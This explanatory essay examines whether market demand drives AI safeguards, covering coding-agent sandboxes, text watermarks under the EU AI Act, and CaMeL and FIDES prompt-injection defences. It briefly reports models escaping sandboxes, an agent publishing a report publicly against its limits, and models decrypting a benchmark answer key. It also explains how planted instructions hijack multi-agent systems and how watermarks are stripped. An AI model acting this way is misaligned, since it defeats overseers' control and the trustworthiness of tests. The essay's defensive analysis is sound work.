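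Alignment researchers disagree about how much commercial value drives interpretability research. Some suspect that AI companies fund much of their safety work because it helps their products, and that it does little to prevent AI from escaping human control. Others accept this for safety work in general but doubt that it applies to interpretability. Reliable methods are expensive to develop for large models, and even without them, engineers can often guess which training data will improve a model. On this view, companies pay for the research because it attracts employees who care about safety, improves their reputation and may help them avoid regulation.

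Career prospects may also help explain why so many young researchers choose interpretability, since the research teaches skills that lead to well-paid jobs in ordinary machine learning. But they may instead choose it because they already enjoy that kind of engineering.

Goodfire should eventually provide better evidence of customer demand than the large labs, because a start-up needs sales to survive. So far, the $150 million it has raised reflects what investors expect customers to want. One customer, Rakuten, wanted a privacy filter.

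### Why a sandbox can mean fewer interruptions

Coding agents need access to a developer's files and commands, which makes their mistakes more dangerous. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally let the model read files freely but asked for the user's approval before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. These requests gave users a chance to stop every risky step, but according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users approved about 93% of them and paid less attention as they piled up.

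A sandbox is a restricted environment for running an agent. Suppose an agent needs to run 100 commands to reorganise a program. Without a sandbox, any of them might delete the developer's personal files or send a password to a stranger, so the agent has to ask the developer for permission each time. With a sandbox, the operating system lets the agent change files only in the project folder and blocks the network. If 84 of the commands need only the project folder, the agent can run them without asking, because the worst it can do is damage the project, which the developer can restore from a backup. The developer then answers 16 questions instead of 100 and can give each one more thought.

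Anthropic reports that its sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, which explains why a developer who never worries about rogue AI might still turn it on. The company doesn't say how much damage the sandbox prevented.

The same developer could avoid even more interruptions by turning off the prompts without using a sandbox. Claude Code has a setting for this, with the word "dangerously" in its name. Turning off the prompts is also less work than using a sandbox, which needs new configuration for each new capability, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By June 2026, 62% of users had either turned off the prompts at some point or told the agent to stop asking about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. Demand for fewer interruptions therefore favours the safe option only if that option is also convenient.

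Anthropic next introduced auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive or reach outside the user's environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment comparing it with human review. During a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, a research company replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether each tester approved it. Testers blocked the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

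Human review added little to the classifier. The testers caught only six commands that auto mode missed, so using both would have stopped 943 instead of 937. The testers were probably less careful than they would have been with their own files, because they had less to lose in a test environment. Still, the decline during a session fits what Anthropic saw among real users, who by then were approving 97% of requests. The same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they do exercise judgement when a question seems worth their time.

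Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most of Anthropic's non-enterprise plans in August 2026. The payroll company Gusto, an Anthropic customer, had adopted it because constant approval requests were pushing engineers to bypass the checks altogether. At Anthropic, auto mode stopped an agent that tried to publish a report on a public website after failing to upload it to an internal drive. Any business would want to prevent that, as would researchers who worry about agents ignoring limits to finish a task.

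### Containment for the sake of reliability

Many businesses restrict their agents in simpler ways. Some teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed let an agent read a system but not change it, so it can only write a report for an engineer. Others let the agent make changes in a sandbox, where automatic checks run before any change reaches the real system. In the survey, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. The teams chose these limits mainly because their agents were unreliable, but the limits also provided some security.

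Customers have a reason to loosen the limits on their agents as models improve. A shop whose refund agent makes one mistake in 20 will want a person to approve every refund. If the agent makes one in 10,000, paying someone to approve refunds probably costs more than the mistakes do. Yet an agent that rarely fails can do more damage when it does, because people trust it with more. Anthropic says it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. It also found that better models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways around restrictions. Some have escaped a sandbox to finish a task.

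Sandboxes have limits that buyers often can't judge. According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox built into Claude Code restricts commands but not the agent's file-editing tools, and an agent in any sandbox with network access can still leak whatever it can read. Willison (2026), a software developer, complains that sandbox makers rarely document their products well enough for outsiders to know how far to trust them, though he praises Anthropic's account of its own.

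### What these tools miss

Containment can also interfere with monitoring. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, originally ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one. Corporate security teams found that their monitoring software couldn't detect activity inside it. Anthropic now lets them export the agent's event logs, but concedes that reading logs afterwards is not the same as watching live. Also, if text planted in a document tricks an agent into sending files to an outsider, the log may show only a successful, authorised request.

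Test suites are limited in a different way, because they cover only failures that somebody has seen or imagined. The refund agent's suite will include the kettle case but probably not an attempt to copy the customer database. Some models can also detect when they are being tested. Claude models have identified the benchmark they were running on and decrypted its answer key, so a good score may not predict how a model will behave outside the test.

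Traces could reveal unexpected failures, but only if somebody reads them. Suppose the shop's agent handles 10,000 requests a day and each trace takes three minutes to read. Reading a random 1% would take five hours a day. If two runs a day went seriously wrong, the reader would find one about every 50 days.

Developers therefore look where they expect trouble. Pan and colleagues found that some teams have an AI model score each answer, then send an expert the doubtful ones and a random sample of the rest. This saves a lot of reading, but the model checks only what the developers asked about, which is usually whether the agent did its job. Customer complaints direct attention in the same way, as when the kettle buyer's complaint led the developer to open that trace.

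If an agent harms an outsider, the shop might never get a complaint. Suppose the shop asked an agent to increase sales and the agent posted fake reviews of a competitor. Sales might rise and every test might pass. The trace would contain each review, but nobody at the shop would have a reason to open the trace.

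## A case of non-adoption: watermarks in AI-written text

If a shop's AI agent posts fake reviews of a competitor, the competitor, the review site and its readers have the most reason to find out. A text watermark could help them. It is a pattern in a model's choice of words that readers can't see but software can detect. OpenAI reportedly had one ready by 2023 but did not release it, although its survey showed strong public support for a way to detect AI text. In October 2026, it announced a watermark for ChatGPT's text in the European Union, where the law now requires one.

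### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible next token, turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random according to those probabilities. *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, proposes biasing that choice. Before each pick, the software uses the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into "green" tokens and the rest, then adds a small bonus to the scores of the green ones. The division changes from one token to the next, so no token is always green.

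Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each step, and the model has a 50% chance of describing an evening as "cold" and a 50% chance of describing it as "chilly". If only "chilly" is green and its score rises by 0.62, its chance rises to 65%. Both words suit the sentence, so the reader doesn't notice the change.

To test a passage, a detector works out which words were green and counts them. In 200 words written without the watermark, about 100 will be green by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1. If the detector finds 130, the result is

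z = (130 − 100) / 7.1 ≈ 4.2

The z-score measures how many standard deviations the count is above the number expected by chance. Fewer than one unmarked passage in 50,000 would have 130 or more green words, so anyone running the test can be fairly confident that the text came from the watermarked model.

Other watermarks don't favour any words. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who spent two years on a safety project at OpenAI, proposed one in 2022. The model keeps its normal probabilities for the next word, but a number computed from a secret key and the last few words replaces the random number that would normally decide which word it picks. Someone with the key can later check whether the text matches the choices the key would have produced. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text belongs to this family, and so does Claude's watermark, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works*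 (2026). InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* correctly places Claude's watermark at the sampling stage, where the model picks each word, but describes it as a green list, which doesn't fit Anthropic's account.

### Why short or reworded text defeats it

The evidence for a watermark grows slowly with the length of the text. If 65% of the words are green, the z-score is about 0.3 times the square root of the number of words. A 50-word passage with 33 green words has a z-score of 2.3. About one unmarked passage in 60 would score at least that high by chance, so a teacher who accused students on that basis would soon accuse an innocent one.

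Predictable text is also hard to mark. In Anthropic's example, the only word that fits after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia" is "Mathematica". If that word has a 99.9% chance and a green alternative has 0.1%, the bonus of 0.62 raises the alternative to 0.2%. Computer code and mathematics offer fewer choices than an essay, so they carry less of the pattern.

Rewording weakens the pattern. In the simplest green-list scheme, whether a word is green depends on the word before it, so replacing one word removes the evidence from both that word and the next. If someone replaces a quarter of the words at random, about 56% of the neighbouring pairs remain intact. In the 200-word passage, the expected number of green words falls from 130 to 117, and the z-score from 4.2 to 2.4. The detector would then need about 560 words to reach a z-score of 4, up from 180.

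Translation replaces every word, so it can remove the watermark altogether. Cropping leaves less text to test. *PostMark* (2024) notes that most watermarks become less effective after these changes. It also notes that most need access to the model's scores, so only the provider can apply them. A school, for example, can't add such a watermark to ChatGPT's answers itself.

### Why OpenAI held its watermark back

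The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that OpenAI had built a tool to detect text written by ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's summary of the story, *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector* (2024), the tool had been ready for about a year and was 99.9% effective when it had enough text. Releasing it was reportedly "just a matter of pressing a button".

OpenAI commissioned two surveys in April 2023, and Willison (2024), in *There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT*, quotes the Journal's account of them. People around the world supported an AI detection tool by four to one, but 69% of ChatGPT users thought it would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival didn't.

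The four-to-one result measures what the public wanted, but most of the benefit of a watermark goes to people who read AI text, who needn't be OpenAI's customers. The disadvantage falls on users who would rather nobody knew where their text came from. The benefit to readers is a positive externality, which markets undersupply. The survey didn't measure how much less people would use ChatGPT, but if the 30% cut their use by a third, the total would fall by 10%. That would matter to OpenAI, because its users can open a competitor's website in a few seconds.

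Still, the 30% figure is weak evidence of what users would have done. Respondents were answering a hypothetical question, and they might not have bothered to switch over something invisible. The question also specified that a rival had no watermark. If every provider had one, users would have less reason to leave. Willison pointed out that with several good models available, a watermark in only one would put its provider at a disadvantage without stopping determined cheats.

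Schools were the obvious buyers for a detector, and OpenAI's staff discussed offering it to educators or to companies that help them find plagiarism. But a detector is only useful to schools if students' text carries the watermark, and the better the detector worked, the more reason students would have to use something else. OpenAI would have had to risk losing revenue from students to sell the detector to schools.

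OpenAI gave other reasons in an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). Its method was very accurate and still worked after local changes such as paraphrasing, but it was easy to defeat by translating the text or having another model reword it. A user could also defeat it by asking ChatGPT to put a special character between every two words and then deleting those characters. This works when the watermark bases each choice on the text just before it, because deleting the characters changes the text the detector uses to check that choice.

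The company also worried that a watermark could stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI to improve writing that is otherwise their own. This would be a problem even if the detector never made a mistake, because correctly finding that AI chose many of the words does not show who had the ideas.

OpenAI's last concern was that even a low rate of false alarms produces many of them when people check a lot of text. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, of which 1,000 come from a watermarked model. If the detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it accuses 950 students correctly and 90 wrongly, so about one accusation in twelve is false. If students reword their essays enough to cut detection to 17%, the detector catches only 170 of them and still wrongly accuses 90 others, so more than a third of the accusations are false. The users' worry about false accusations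 was therefore reasonable. A stricter cut-off would accuse fewer innocent students but miss more AI text.

These were good reasons not to let schools rely on the tool, but weaker reasons to withhold it altogether, since OpenAI could have added the watermark and limited the detector to researchers, as it later did.

### What the law changed

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems, while those already on the market had until 2 December, an extension that EU lawmakers agreed in June. The law firm Ropes & Gray gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

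The rule largely exempts source code. The final guidelines also exempt translations and light corrections, though not summaries or substantial rewrites, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026). The Act requires marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but the European Commission concluded that no single existing technique meets all four requirements. A voluntary code of practice, which about 190 organisations have signed, therefore generally combines a watermark with signed metadata, a tamper-evident note attached to a file. Plain text loses this note when someone copies it out of the file, so the code has simpler requirements for it. Signatories must also offer detection tools, generally for free.

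The three largest providers responded differently. Anthropic announced in August that new Claude models would watermark their text, and says it did this to comply with the Act. It applies the watermark worldwide because it doesn't yet have a lasting way to limit it by region. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that customers can't turn it off. By December, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the company had extended the watermark to its older models, including when customers use them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. For six of these models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how much word choice varies.

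OpenAI announced its own system, textGrain, on 5 October. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with "significant limitations". Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI planned to watermark eligible text from ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, in the EU over the following weeks. It leaves text from both unmarked elsewhere. API customers anywhere can turn the watermark on for selected models, but it is off by default.

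Google started much earlier. *Watermarking text in LLM outputs* quotes Google's October 2024 statement that SynthID-Text was already running in the Gemini chatbots and "serving millions of users". Google also released the method for others to use. *Are AI Companies Watermarking Their Outputs?*, a guide from the proofreading company Vappingo, says that the watermark now covers text from the Gemini app and website, but that Google's public checking tool handles only images, video and audio.

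| Provider | Text watermark began | Where it applies | Who can check text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | By October 2024 | Gemini app and website | No public checker for pasted text |
| Anthropic | August 2026 | Supported Claude models, worldwide | Approved organisations, such as regulators, journalists and schools, and some businesses |
| OpenAI | October 2026 | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU; optional for API customers | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

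### Why images were easier

OpenAI was quicker to mark images. In early 2024, it began attaching signed metadata to pictures from DALL·E 3, using the C2PA industry standard. Metadata can record how a picture was made and edited, but a screenshot removes it. On 19 May 2026, the company added Google's SynthID watermark, which changes the pixels imperceptibly and is more likely to survive a screenshot (OpenAI, *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026). It extended SynthID to audio at the end of July. Anyone can check a picture or recording for these marks by uploading it to OpenAI's website.

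Part of the difference is technical. A 1,000-by-1,000-pixel picture has a million pixels, and software can adjust many of them slightly without changing what people see. A 200-word answer has at most a few hundred word choices, and the meaning determines many of those. People also routinely reword a paragraph when they use it, while few redraw a picture before posting it.

Customers probably also objected less to marked images. A company that uses AI to illustrate an advert loses little from an invisible watermark, but a student who submits an AI-written essay could fail the course because of one. OpenAI said in 2024 that it put audio and images first because people widely considered them riskier.

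It is hard to say how much the law mattered for images. OpenAI added SynthID more than two months before Article 50(2) took effect, but by then it knew about the requirement. The metadata is better evidence that OpenAI would have done something anyway, since it began adding metadata to images more than two years before the deadline.

### Whether the watermark was as good as promised

Kirchenbauer and colleagues claimed that a watermark could have a negligible effect on quality, and later evidence supports this. Google tested SynthID-Text on nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found no significant difference in users' ratings. When Anthropic announced its watermark, some people complained that it would make Claude's writing worse. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that experts rejected this claim.

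Accuracy depends much more on the text. In *Watermark for LLM-Generated Text* (2024), the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that Google's version looked "pretty good" because it worked on passages as short as 200 tokens. OpenAI's test results for textGrain were less impressive at that length. Rijo reports that, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages about psychology and 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics.

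Those figures don't contradict the 99.9% in the Journal's report, which applied only when there was enough text. The effect of editing is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's 2024 claim that its method was effective against paraphrasing, because detection of textGrain fell to 17% after a quarter of the words were changed. The two methods may differ, or OpenAI may have used harder tests in 2026. Either way, "99.9% effective" was misleading about how well detection would work on edited text.

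A watermark can therefore catch people who paste long answers without changing them, which may include many students. It is much less useful against anyone who expects a check. Brookings similarly concluded that watermarks can help identify most text from popular models but will be "of limited use in high-stakes settings". Someone running a disinformation campaign can have a second model reword everything, or use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Whoever runs it controls how it picks words, so they can leave the watermark out. Christ, Gunn and colleagues have instead built a watermark into a model's parameters and proved that under certain conditions users can't remove it, but that doesn't help with models whose makers choose not to include it.

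Whether a watermark helps catch fake reviews depends largely on who runs the detector. A single 50-word review is too short to test reliably. But if a site pooled 20 reviews of that length from one account, and 65% of the words were green, the z-score would be about 9.5, which is overwhelming evidence of a watermark. However, the site might have trouble getting a detector. Anthropic's list of eligible organisations doesn't mention review sites, and OpenAI limits access to researchers and expert organisations. Both companies have reason to be careful about access, because anyone who can run the detector freely can keep editing a text until it is no longer flagged.

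### Demand, law or technical weakness

OpenAI's rollout is the best evidence of the Act's effect, because ChatGPT's watermark is a default only in the EU. OpenAI says that starting in one region gives it "room to learn", but it could have started in any region, and it presented the launch as a response to the Act. Anthropic also gives the Act as its reason. Without the Act, probably neither company would have watermarked its text in 2026.

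It is harder to explain why OpenAI hadn't released its watermark earlier. Technical weakness can't be the whole reason, since the watermark was still easy to remove when OpenAI released it, and Google had released one with similar flaws. But a company can reasonably decide not to release a flawed tool until the law requires it. OpenAI's survey shows that it was thinking about losing users, though not how much this affected its decision. Both concerns were reasons to wait, so we can't infer from the delay which mattered more.

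Google put a watermark in Gemini's text almost two years before the law applied, with no sign that customers had asked for it. This complicates the idea that customers' objections kept watermarks out. Google may have wanted the watermark for its own purposes, such as recognising Gemini's text on the web. It also took less of a risk with its users than OpenAI would have taken by giving schools a detector, because teachers had no public way to check an essay for Gemini's watermark.

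Claude's watermark is a clearer test of whether a safeguard can spread without customer demand. Anthropic applies it to all its current models everywhere, customers can't refuse it, and many of them didn't want it. Goedecke, in *Readers can't identify watermarked AI text*, describes people as "pretty unhappy" about the announcement. InfoQ reported that a free tool for removing watermarks gained thousands of stars (the equivalent of likes) on the code-sharing site GitHub in less than a day. So a law can spread a safeguard that few customers asked for, even to countries where the law doesn't apply. The watermark reached those countries because Anthropic found it hard to treat Europe separately, which OpenAI found a way to do.

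The law may also create some customer demand for watermarks. Businesses that build products on Claude can have duties under Article 50 too, and *Anthropic's new watermarking could let AI businesses outsource EU compliance* (Borak, 2026) suggests that they could rely on Anthropic's watermark to help meet them. Anthropic already lets some businesses use its detector to check their output for this purpose. Such a business might now choose a provider partly because it watermarks text, much as banks want audit logs for their regulators. That demand would probably disappear if the EU repealed the rule.

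Outside the EU, the market now resembles the situation in OpenAI's survey question, except that Claude has the watermark and ChatGPT, by default, doesn't. Goedecke predicted that users would not leave Claude in large numbers. US usage figures from before and after August could test this, but both companies released new models in those months, which would make any effect harder to isolate. A simpler measure is the share of OpenAI's API customers who turn the watermark on where no law requires it, which would show how many want one for their own reasons.

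## Other sound proposals that found no buyers

Text watermarks eventually had a law behind them, but many other safety proposals have had neither a law nor paying customers, and some have hardly got beyond research papers. In their 2024 count of 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, Delaney and colleagues found that 39% were about human feedback and 24% about interpretability. Two (3%) were about safety by design, which means finding new ways to build AI that is safe from the start. One (1%) was about model organisms, which are models deliberately given a flaw, such as a habit of deceiving people, so that researchers can study it. None was about multi-agent safety, which deals with the risks that arise when AI systems interact.

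The zero is a little misleading, because the search relied partly on words in titles and so missed work such as DeepMind's Melting Pot, a set of tests of how AI agents cooperate. But the general pattern is clear enough, and the companies' incentives help explain it.

### Three incentives and a forecast

Human feedback serves all three of the incentives that Delaney and colleagues consider, which are reputation, regulation and usefulness. It makes a chatbot less likely to insult people, less likely to produce illegal content and much more helpful.

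AI companies have little incentive to study model organisms, which are models deliberately built with flaws such as deception. Few customers ask about them, and news that a company had built a deceptive AI might alarm the public. The results could give governments evidence for stricter rules. If a company's own experiments show how its product might fail, a court may also be more likely to find the company negligent if the product later fails that way. Because the flawed models are simpler than the company's best ones, studying them does little to improve what it sells. Delaney and colleagues therefore forecast that the topic would stay unattractive to AI companies, although they thought Anthropic might continue because its researchers had pioneered it.

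Anthropic did continue, training a model in 2025 to pursue a hidden objective and having teams of researchers try to discover it. OpenAI's work that year fits the forecast less well. Its researchers trained models on bad answers in one narrow area and studied why the models then misbehaved in others. OpenAI may have had a commercial reason missing from the forecast, because a customer who trains a model on flawed data could cause the same problem by accident. Still, two projects are too few to show that the incentives have changed. A proper test would repeat the 2024 count for papers from 2025 and 2026.

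### Which harms companies study

Research on what happens after people start using AI is also scarce. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) searched the titles and abstracts of generative AI papers for terms from high-stakes areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Only 4% of papers from five large AI companies matched, compared with 6% from six American universities. These are shares of all generative AI papers, not just safety papers.

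Universities don't have AI products to protect, so the small difference between 4% and 6% suggests that commercial incentives are only part of the explanation. Strauss and colleagues also blame outsiders' lack of access to data on how people use AI, and a preoccupation with existential risk.

The breakdown by topic is better evidence about incentives. The companies published 24 papers on accuracy, which covers made-up facts and coding errors, and the universities published 28. Since the universities published more than twice as many papers overall, accuracy came up about twice as often in the companies' research. On misinformation, which includes spam and phishing, the companies published 8 papers and the universities 53, so it came up about a third as often in the companies' research. Customers suffer directly when a model makes things up, but most phishing victims are not customers of the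 company whose model wrote the email. The numbers are small and come from a crude keyword search, but they are consistent with companies mainly studying the harms their customers notice.

### How CaMeL stops planted instructions

Customers do notice the harm from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document and an AI agent that reads the text obeys them. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) notes that it tops a widely used list of risks from the software security organisation OWASP. Most defences train the model to resist planted instructions or try to filter them out, which makes attacks less likely to work but doesn't rule them out.

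*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) proposed CaMeL, which limits what an agent can do even if planted text fools a model. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains the design. Suppose a manager asks an agent to summarise some job applications and send the summary to a colleague, Julie. One application contains a hidden line telling the AI to email every applicant's details to an outside address. An ordinary agent reads the manager's request and the applications together, and may follow the hidden instruction as well as the manager's.

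CaMeL divides the work between two models. A planning model receives the manager's request but not the applications. It writes a short program that fetches the applications, has them summarised and sends the result to Julie. The other model reads the applications but has no tools, so it can only return text. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. The hidden line might spoil the summary, but it can't make the system email the outside address, because the program has no such step.

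The guarantee covers only which steps the agent can take. If the program invites every qualified applicant to an interview, a planted sentence could still cause the second model to label an unqualified applicant as qualified. The attacker can influence which branch of the program runs, but can't add a new one. A business can reduce the remaining risk with rules about data, such as sending private information only to people entitled to see it.

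### What the guarantee costs

The planning model has to write the whole program before the agent has read anything, so it needs a description of each tool's output format. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these descriptions to the tools to get reasonable results. Some tasks can't be planned in advance. For example, an agent buying a lamp may find at checkout that it has to log in with a code from the user's email. An ordinary agent can look for the code, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already includes that step.

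How much CaMeL reduces usefulness depends heavily on the tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five AI models on 112 multi-step professional tasks in which several agents worked together. Using CaMeL for each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. In a test reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own defence completed 59, though its developers had an interest in that result and had to adapt CaMeL for the comparison. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL was much slower than simple filters and defensive prompts.

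CaMeL's worst result comes from *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which has 60 tasks that all require the agent to change its plan because of something it finds along the way. Without any defence or attack, an agent using GPT-4o completed 53% of them. With CaMeL, that agent and those using the three other models in the main comparison completed none. CaMeL also let no attacks through, but this doesn't show that it can protect a working agent, because the agents completed no tasks.

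Li and colleagues argue that earlier tests hid this problem. In AgentDojo, the standard benchmark for these defences, only 6 of 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan, whereas every task in their own benchmark does. A company whose agent compiles the same report each month would lose much less from CaMeL than one whose agent shops on unfamiliar websites.

How much CaMeL helps also depends on how well the model resists attacks without it. In a separate test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against undefended agents using GPT-4.1, an older model. The rate was 1.5% for Claude Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5. They warn that cleverer attacks might still work on the newer models, but a customer who saw these figures could reasonably doubt that CaMeL would add much.

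Suppose a company's agents do 1,000 tasks a day worth $5 each, and CaMeL would make another 13% of them fail, at a cost of $650 a day. If one task in 10,000 is attacked, and 1.5% of attacks would succeed without CaMeL, the company prevents one successful attack about every 670 days. CaMeL is then worth the cost only if such an attack would do more than about $430,000 of damage. If attackers improved until 30% of attempts succeeded, the threshold would fall to about $22,000, so demand could rise quickly after a few bad incidents, even if the technology stayed the same. But the company would still count only its own losses, and in the job applications example, much of the harm would fall on the applicants.

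### The parts that reached products

Two large companies have put related ideas into products, and both changed the design in ways that keep the agent more useful. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a model that checks each action the browser's AI agent proposes. The checker sees information about the action but not the web page, so text on the page can't reach it directly. Parker says that CaMeL partly inspired this design, and Google repeats the point when it promotes the browser to business customers.

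Unlike CaMeL's planning model, Chrome's main model still reads web pages and revises its plan as it goes. This lets it deal with an unexpected login page, but planted text can still mislead it. The user then depends on the checker to notice that the proposed action doesn't serve their goal. The checker is another AI model, so it provides protection without CaMeL's guarantee.

In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES, a closer relative of CaMeL, to its software for building agents. FIDES labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and checks the labels before the agent uses a sensitive tool. In Microsoft's example, a bug report on a public website contains instructions to open a file of passwords and post the contents as a reply. The agent may open the file, but FIDES blocks the reply because private data can't go into a public reply. The main model can still change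 its plan, as long as each action follows the rules.

FIDES is experimental, and developers have to choose to use it. If they forget to label a data source, the system treats it as trusted and public. Once untrusted text enters a run, the whole run counts as untrusted unless the developer removes the text. This may block harmless actions too. Microsoft advises developers to skip FIDES for prototypes and for agents that can do nothing worse than give a wrong answer.

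Microsoft also promotes benefits that customers already want. FIDES records each decision, which gives a company an audit trail for compliance. Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* says this approach can reduce the need for people to intervene, a benefit that also helped make sandboxes attractive. But developers can set FIDES to ask a person to approve an action it would otherwise block. If people approve those requests as readily as Claude Code's users did, much of the protection will disappear.

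### Whether CaMeL is technically sound

CaMeL's guarantee applies to a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that it can fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses CaMeL. In their demonstration, one agent fetches information about job applicants from a database, a second coordinates the work and a third sends messages. The database contains a planted instruction. The first two agents correctly treat it as untrusted data, but the second includes it in its request to the third. The third treats the whole request as coming from its user and emails the applicants' details to an outsider.

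Peters-Gill and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that any such team of agents has this flaw if at least one of its tools returns untrusted data. Their repair sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In their tests, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it separately, and none with the repair. The repair lowered the completion rate for professional tasks by another 3.2 percentage points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models. No author lists an affiliation with any of the three companies that had published no multi-agent safety papers in the 2024 count.

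Li and colleagues conclude that nearly all current defences, including CaMeL, are far from ready for real use, though they don't claim that attackers can break CaMeL. The best compromise in their tests was a model that Meta had trained to resist planted instructions. It completed about 53% of tasks while under attack, and about 9% of attacks succeeded. Many businesses would prefer that to a perfectly secure agent that completes no tasks.

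CaMeL is a sound way to secure one agent doing predictable work. But it is not yet a finished product, so its slow spread is only weak evidence that the market neglects good security.

### When a safeguard gets cheaper

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers address more severe dangers, such as a user seeking help with a biological weapon. Anthropic writes a list, called a constitution, of what its model may and may not discuss. It then uses AI to write many examples of allowed and forbidden conversations, and trains classifiers to tell them apart. The classifiers check both the user's requests and the model's answers.

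Business customers get little direct benefit from these classifiers, which need extra computing power and sometimes block harmless questions. Anthropic's first version added noticeably to the cost of running a model. The company reported that a later version needed much less extra computing power and blocked far fewer harmless questions.

Much of the saving in computing comes from checking conversations in stages. Suppose a thorough check adds 20% to the cost of each conversation. If a simpler check costs 1% and sends only the most suspicious 5% of conversations for the thorough one, the average cost falls to 2%. Small changes in the refusal rate matter too. For a provider that receives 10 million harmless requests a day, cutting needless refusals from 0.5% to 0.05% would spare 45,000 people a day from an unhelpful answer. (These figures are invented.)

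Lower costs make it easier for Anthropic to keep the classifiers and for competitors to copy them. But Anthropic was already using such classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before it published the cheaper version, so lower costs don't explain why it adopted them. Its own safety policy called for stronger protection against this kind of misuse. A provider can therefore adopt a safeguard that few customers want if it is willing to pay for it and customers don't mind the safeguard enough to leave.

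### Model cards with the limits left out

A model card is a document that describes a model's training, intended use, test results and limits. Cards could help buyers, who can't inspect a model's safety for themselves. They have become common on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, but the information most relevant to safety is often missing. Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 of the site's cards and found that developers filled in the training section most consistently. The sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact were among the most neglected.

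Liang and colleagues also wrote fuller cards for some popular models that had poor ones or none, and found that the new cards were moderately associated with more downloads. This suggests that developers have some reason to write cards. It doesn't show that users want to read about a model's limits, because a better card may also make the model easier to find and use. Downloading a free model is a much smaller commitment than buying one.

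Even a diligent buyer may struggle to use the cards. Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues (2024), in *Building Trust*, point out that developers haven't agreed on how to present safety information, which makes models hard to compare. The lack of a common format may also discourage honesty, because a developer who lists ten weaknesses can look worse than one who leaves the section blank. Large customers could change this by refusing to consider any model without a completed card, but each would bear the burden of insisting while every other user shared the benefit.

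### Four reasons for failure

CaMeL's main problem is that it makes agents less useful, but engineers can reduce this loss. Better models already lose less usefulness with CaMeL, and designs such as FIDES may avoid some of the loss by letting the agent revise its plan. Customers have their own reasons to want protection from prompt injection, so they may buy it once it interferes less with their work.

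Cutting the cost of a safeguard does less to attract buyers when its benefits go mainly to outsiders. As an extreme case from multi-agent safety, Delaney and colleagues mention signs that simple pricing programs have colluded to keep fuel prices high. A petrol station makes more money when its program colludes, at drivers' expense, so it has a reason to avoid a safeguard against collusion even if the safeguard is free. Competition law is a more promising remedy than a better product.

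Other proposals are too immature for anyone to buy. One approach to safety by design is to prove mathematically that an AI system's risk stays below some limit, but researchers don't yet understand current models well enough to do this. Another is to define ideas such as agency precisely enough to design AI around them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long one of the main supporters of this second approach, moved away from it after becoming pessimistic that it would produce results in time. Work at this stage is better suited to public funding than to sales, and the British government has put £59 million into a programme on provable safety.

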